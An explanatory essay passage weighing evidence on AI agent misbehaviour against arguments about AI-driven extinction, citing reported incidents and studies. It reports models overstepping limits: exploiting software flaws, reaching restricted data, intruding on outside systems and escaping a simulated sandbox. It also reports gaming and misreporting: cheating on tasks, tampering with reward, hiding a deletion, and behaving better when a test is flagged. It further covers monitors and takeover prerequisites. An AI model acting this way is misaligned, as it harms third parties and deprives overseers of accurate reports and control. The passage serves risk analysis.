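Until recently, most of this debate relied on thought experiments, but researchers can now observe AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using software and websites. In October, Anthropic described cases in which its Claude models did things they should not have during tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behaviour:

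- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits on a tool for reading web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, a model sent a police department a message saying it might have information about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The model left the name and contact fields blank. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

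Some earlier incidents were more serious. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The testers had told the models they had no internet access but had connected them by mistake.

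Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Most of those transcripts gave a model no opportunity or reason to behave this way, so the low rate in everyday use is weak evidence about what a model would do when it had both. In AISI's test, which provided both, the model overstepped in about a fifth of the runs.

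Less dramatic cheating is much more common. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

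The table shows how much models differ. The bottom figure comes from Faisal and the others from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The rates are averages over 25 scenarios, so a different set of tasks could change them considerably. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI reports that it found cheating in all of its own capability tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tried to cheat in AISI's hacking exercises, and that GPT-5.4 did so 14.1% of the time.

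More capable models do not always behave better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra went beyond its instructions more often than earlier OpenAI models in simulated exercises without its usual safeguards. The low score in Gray Swan's tests was for a later version, and the two groups measured different things. Still, good behaviour on ordinary tasks may not carry over to hacking exercises.

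### Why a model works around an obstacle

Companies train agents partly by rewarding them for completing tasks. Suppose a task is impossible to complete honestly, so that admitting failure earns nothing. A shortcut earns a reward of 1 if the checks miss it, which happens with probability p, and costs a penalty of c if they catch it. The shortcut's average reward is

p − (1 − p)c

Training favours the shortcut whenever c, the penalty divided by the reward, is less than p/(1 − p), where p is the share of shortcuts the checks miss. If the checks miss half of all shortcuts, the penalty must be larger than the reward to discourage them. If they miss 90%, it must be more than nine times the reward. Rewarding a model for admitting failure, or removing impossible tasks, would also help.

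Anthropic tested whether this kind of training leads to worse behaviour. It trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that allowed cheating, then put it in simulated situations similar to the year's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated test environment, attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that none of the company's released models behaved as badly in the same simulations.

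This experiment supports the view, quoted in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), that minor cheating is a warning about how models may behave in more important settings. It also suggests that companies can reduce cheating by fixing the tasks. Gray Swan's wide range of scores also suggests that companies can reduce it, since every company has a reason to make its models persistent, but some of those models rarely cheat.

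In its early investigation of the summer's incidents, Anthropic blamed motivated reasoning and recklessness in the models. The models saw evidence that they were on the real internet but may have explained it away, and they were willing to do harm to solve a narrow exercise. The testers also contributed by giving the models false information about internet access.

Recklessness is very different from a campaign against people. Someone who climbs over a garden fence to catch a train has nothing against the owner and doesn't plan to come back. In nearly all of these cases, the model was similarly trying to finish a task someone had given it, and other people's property was in the way. The police message is harder to explain, but one odd form submission doesn't amount to a campaign.

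To carry out a campaign, an AI system would need a goal that lasted from one task to the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) concluded that the company's models had no dangerous and coherent misaligned goals, though it found limited misalignment in some contexts. The report predates the summer's incidents, and Anthropic was assessing its own models.

Some AI behaviour more closely resembles an adversary's. Anthropic has published case studies in which a model acts on its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human colleague. Its researchers collect such cases to turn abstract worries into measurable behaviour. The cases show that a model can work against the person it is supposed to help, but they give no evidence that it would keep doing so across many tasks.

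### Do current models respond to defences?

A model that finds a way round a restriction is responding to a defence, at least within that task. The response usually doesn't carry over to the next task, because the model starts with no memory of the last one unless people give it records or train it further.

Shared records can serve AI agents in place of memory. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. When agents saw that a teammate had cheated and that the work had been accepted, 94% of them cheated too. On a new problem with no record to look at, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

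Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. In this respect, groups of agents resemble an epidemic that spreads through contact more than an enemy with a plan. This is still a problem for defenders, because a cheat discovered by one agent can quickly spread to all the others.

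A small experiment by the blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, suggests that at least one model also responds to being watched. On one task designed to tempt models, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a test of agents' behaviour cut this to 7%. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

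The model may have been hiding how it would normally behave, or the line may have reminded it what people expected. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. Under either explanation, a low cheating rate in a test is weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested. This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect systems to earn trust in small settings before people give them larger responsibilities.

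### How much depends on people

Current AI systems depend almost completely on people, who build and repair the computers, supply the electricity and decide what the models may use. People can therefore interrupt or restrict these systems in ways they cannot with a volcano or an enemy that has its own supplies. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic paused its hacking tests and some of its training, and added monitors that can block an action before it happens. Earlier in the year, it had discarded three days of training after seeing signs of cheating, then stopped all changes to its main training tasks for about a month.

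Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly cite this as evidence that people are still in control. But the same record shows how control can fail. Anthropic had relied largely on the test environment to contain its models, with too few other barriers. Its human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks. One of the four unauthorised intrusions took place in January, and Anthropic did not find it until August. People can still switch a system off, but they may not know that they need to until they discover the intrusion.

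| Property | Current systems | What a campaign to exterminate people would need |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Partial. They look for weak points in whatever blocks a task | A search for humanity's weak points, and a lasting reason to attack them |
| Response to defence | Substantial within a task, limited between tasks | Planning, concealment and learning over months or years |
| Independence from humans | Very little | Its own power, hardware and repairs after society collapses |

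AI systems are already more than passive hazards, but they are far from the adversary that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Their ability is growing faster than their independence. Models can now find weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, but they still cannot run a power station or a chip factory without people.

The arguments rely on different parts of the table. AI systems already respond to defences to some degree, and that is enough reason to doubt that surviving droughts and eruptions shows much about surviving AI. Predicting extinction requires much more. A deliberate campaign would require all three properties. Extinction as a side effect would not require the system to choose human targets, but the system would have to be able to resist being stopped. In both cases it would also have to be able to keep running without human workers, or it would destroy what it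 depends on, as a predator would if it wiped out its only prey.

Independence is also the easiest of the three to watch. A new version can change a model's behaviour within days, as the difference between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 suggests. Robots, mines and factories that need no people would take much longer to build, and people would have to build the first ones.
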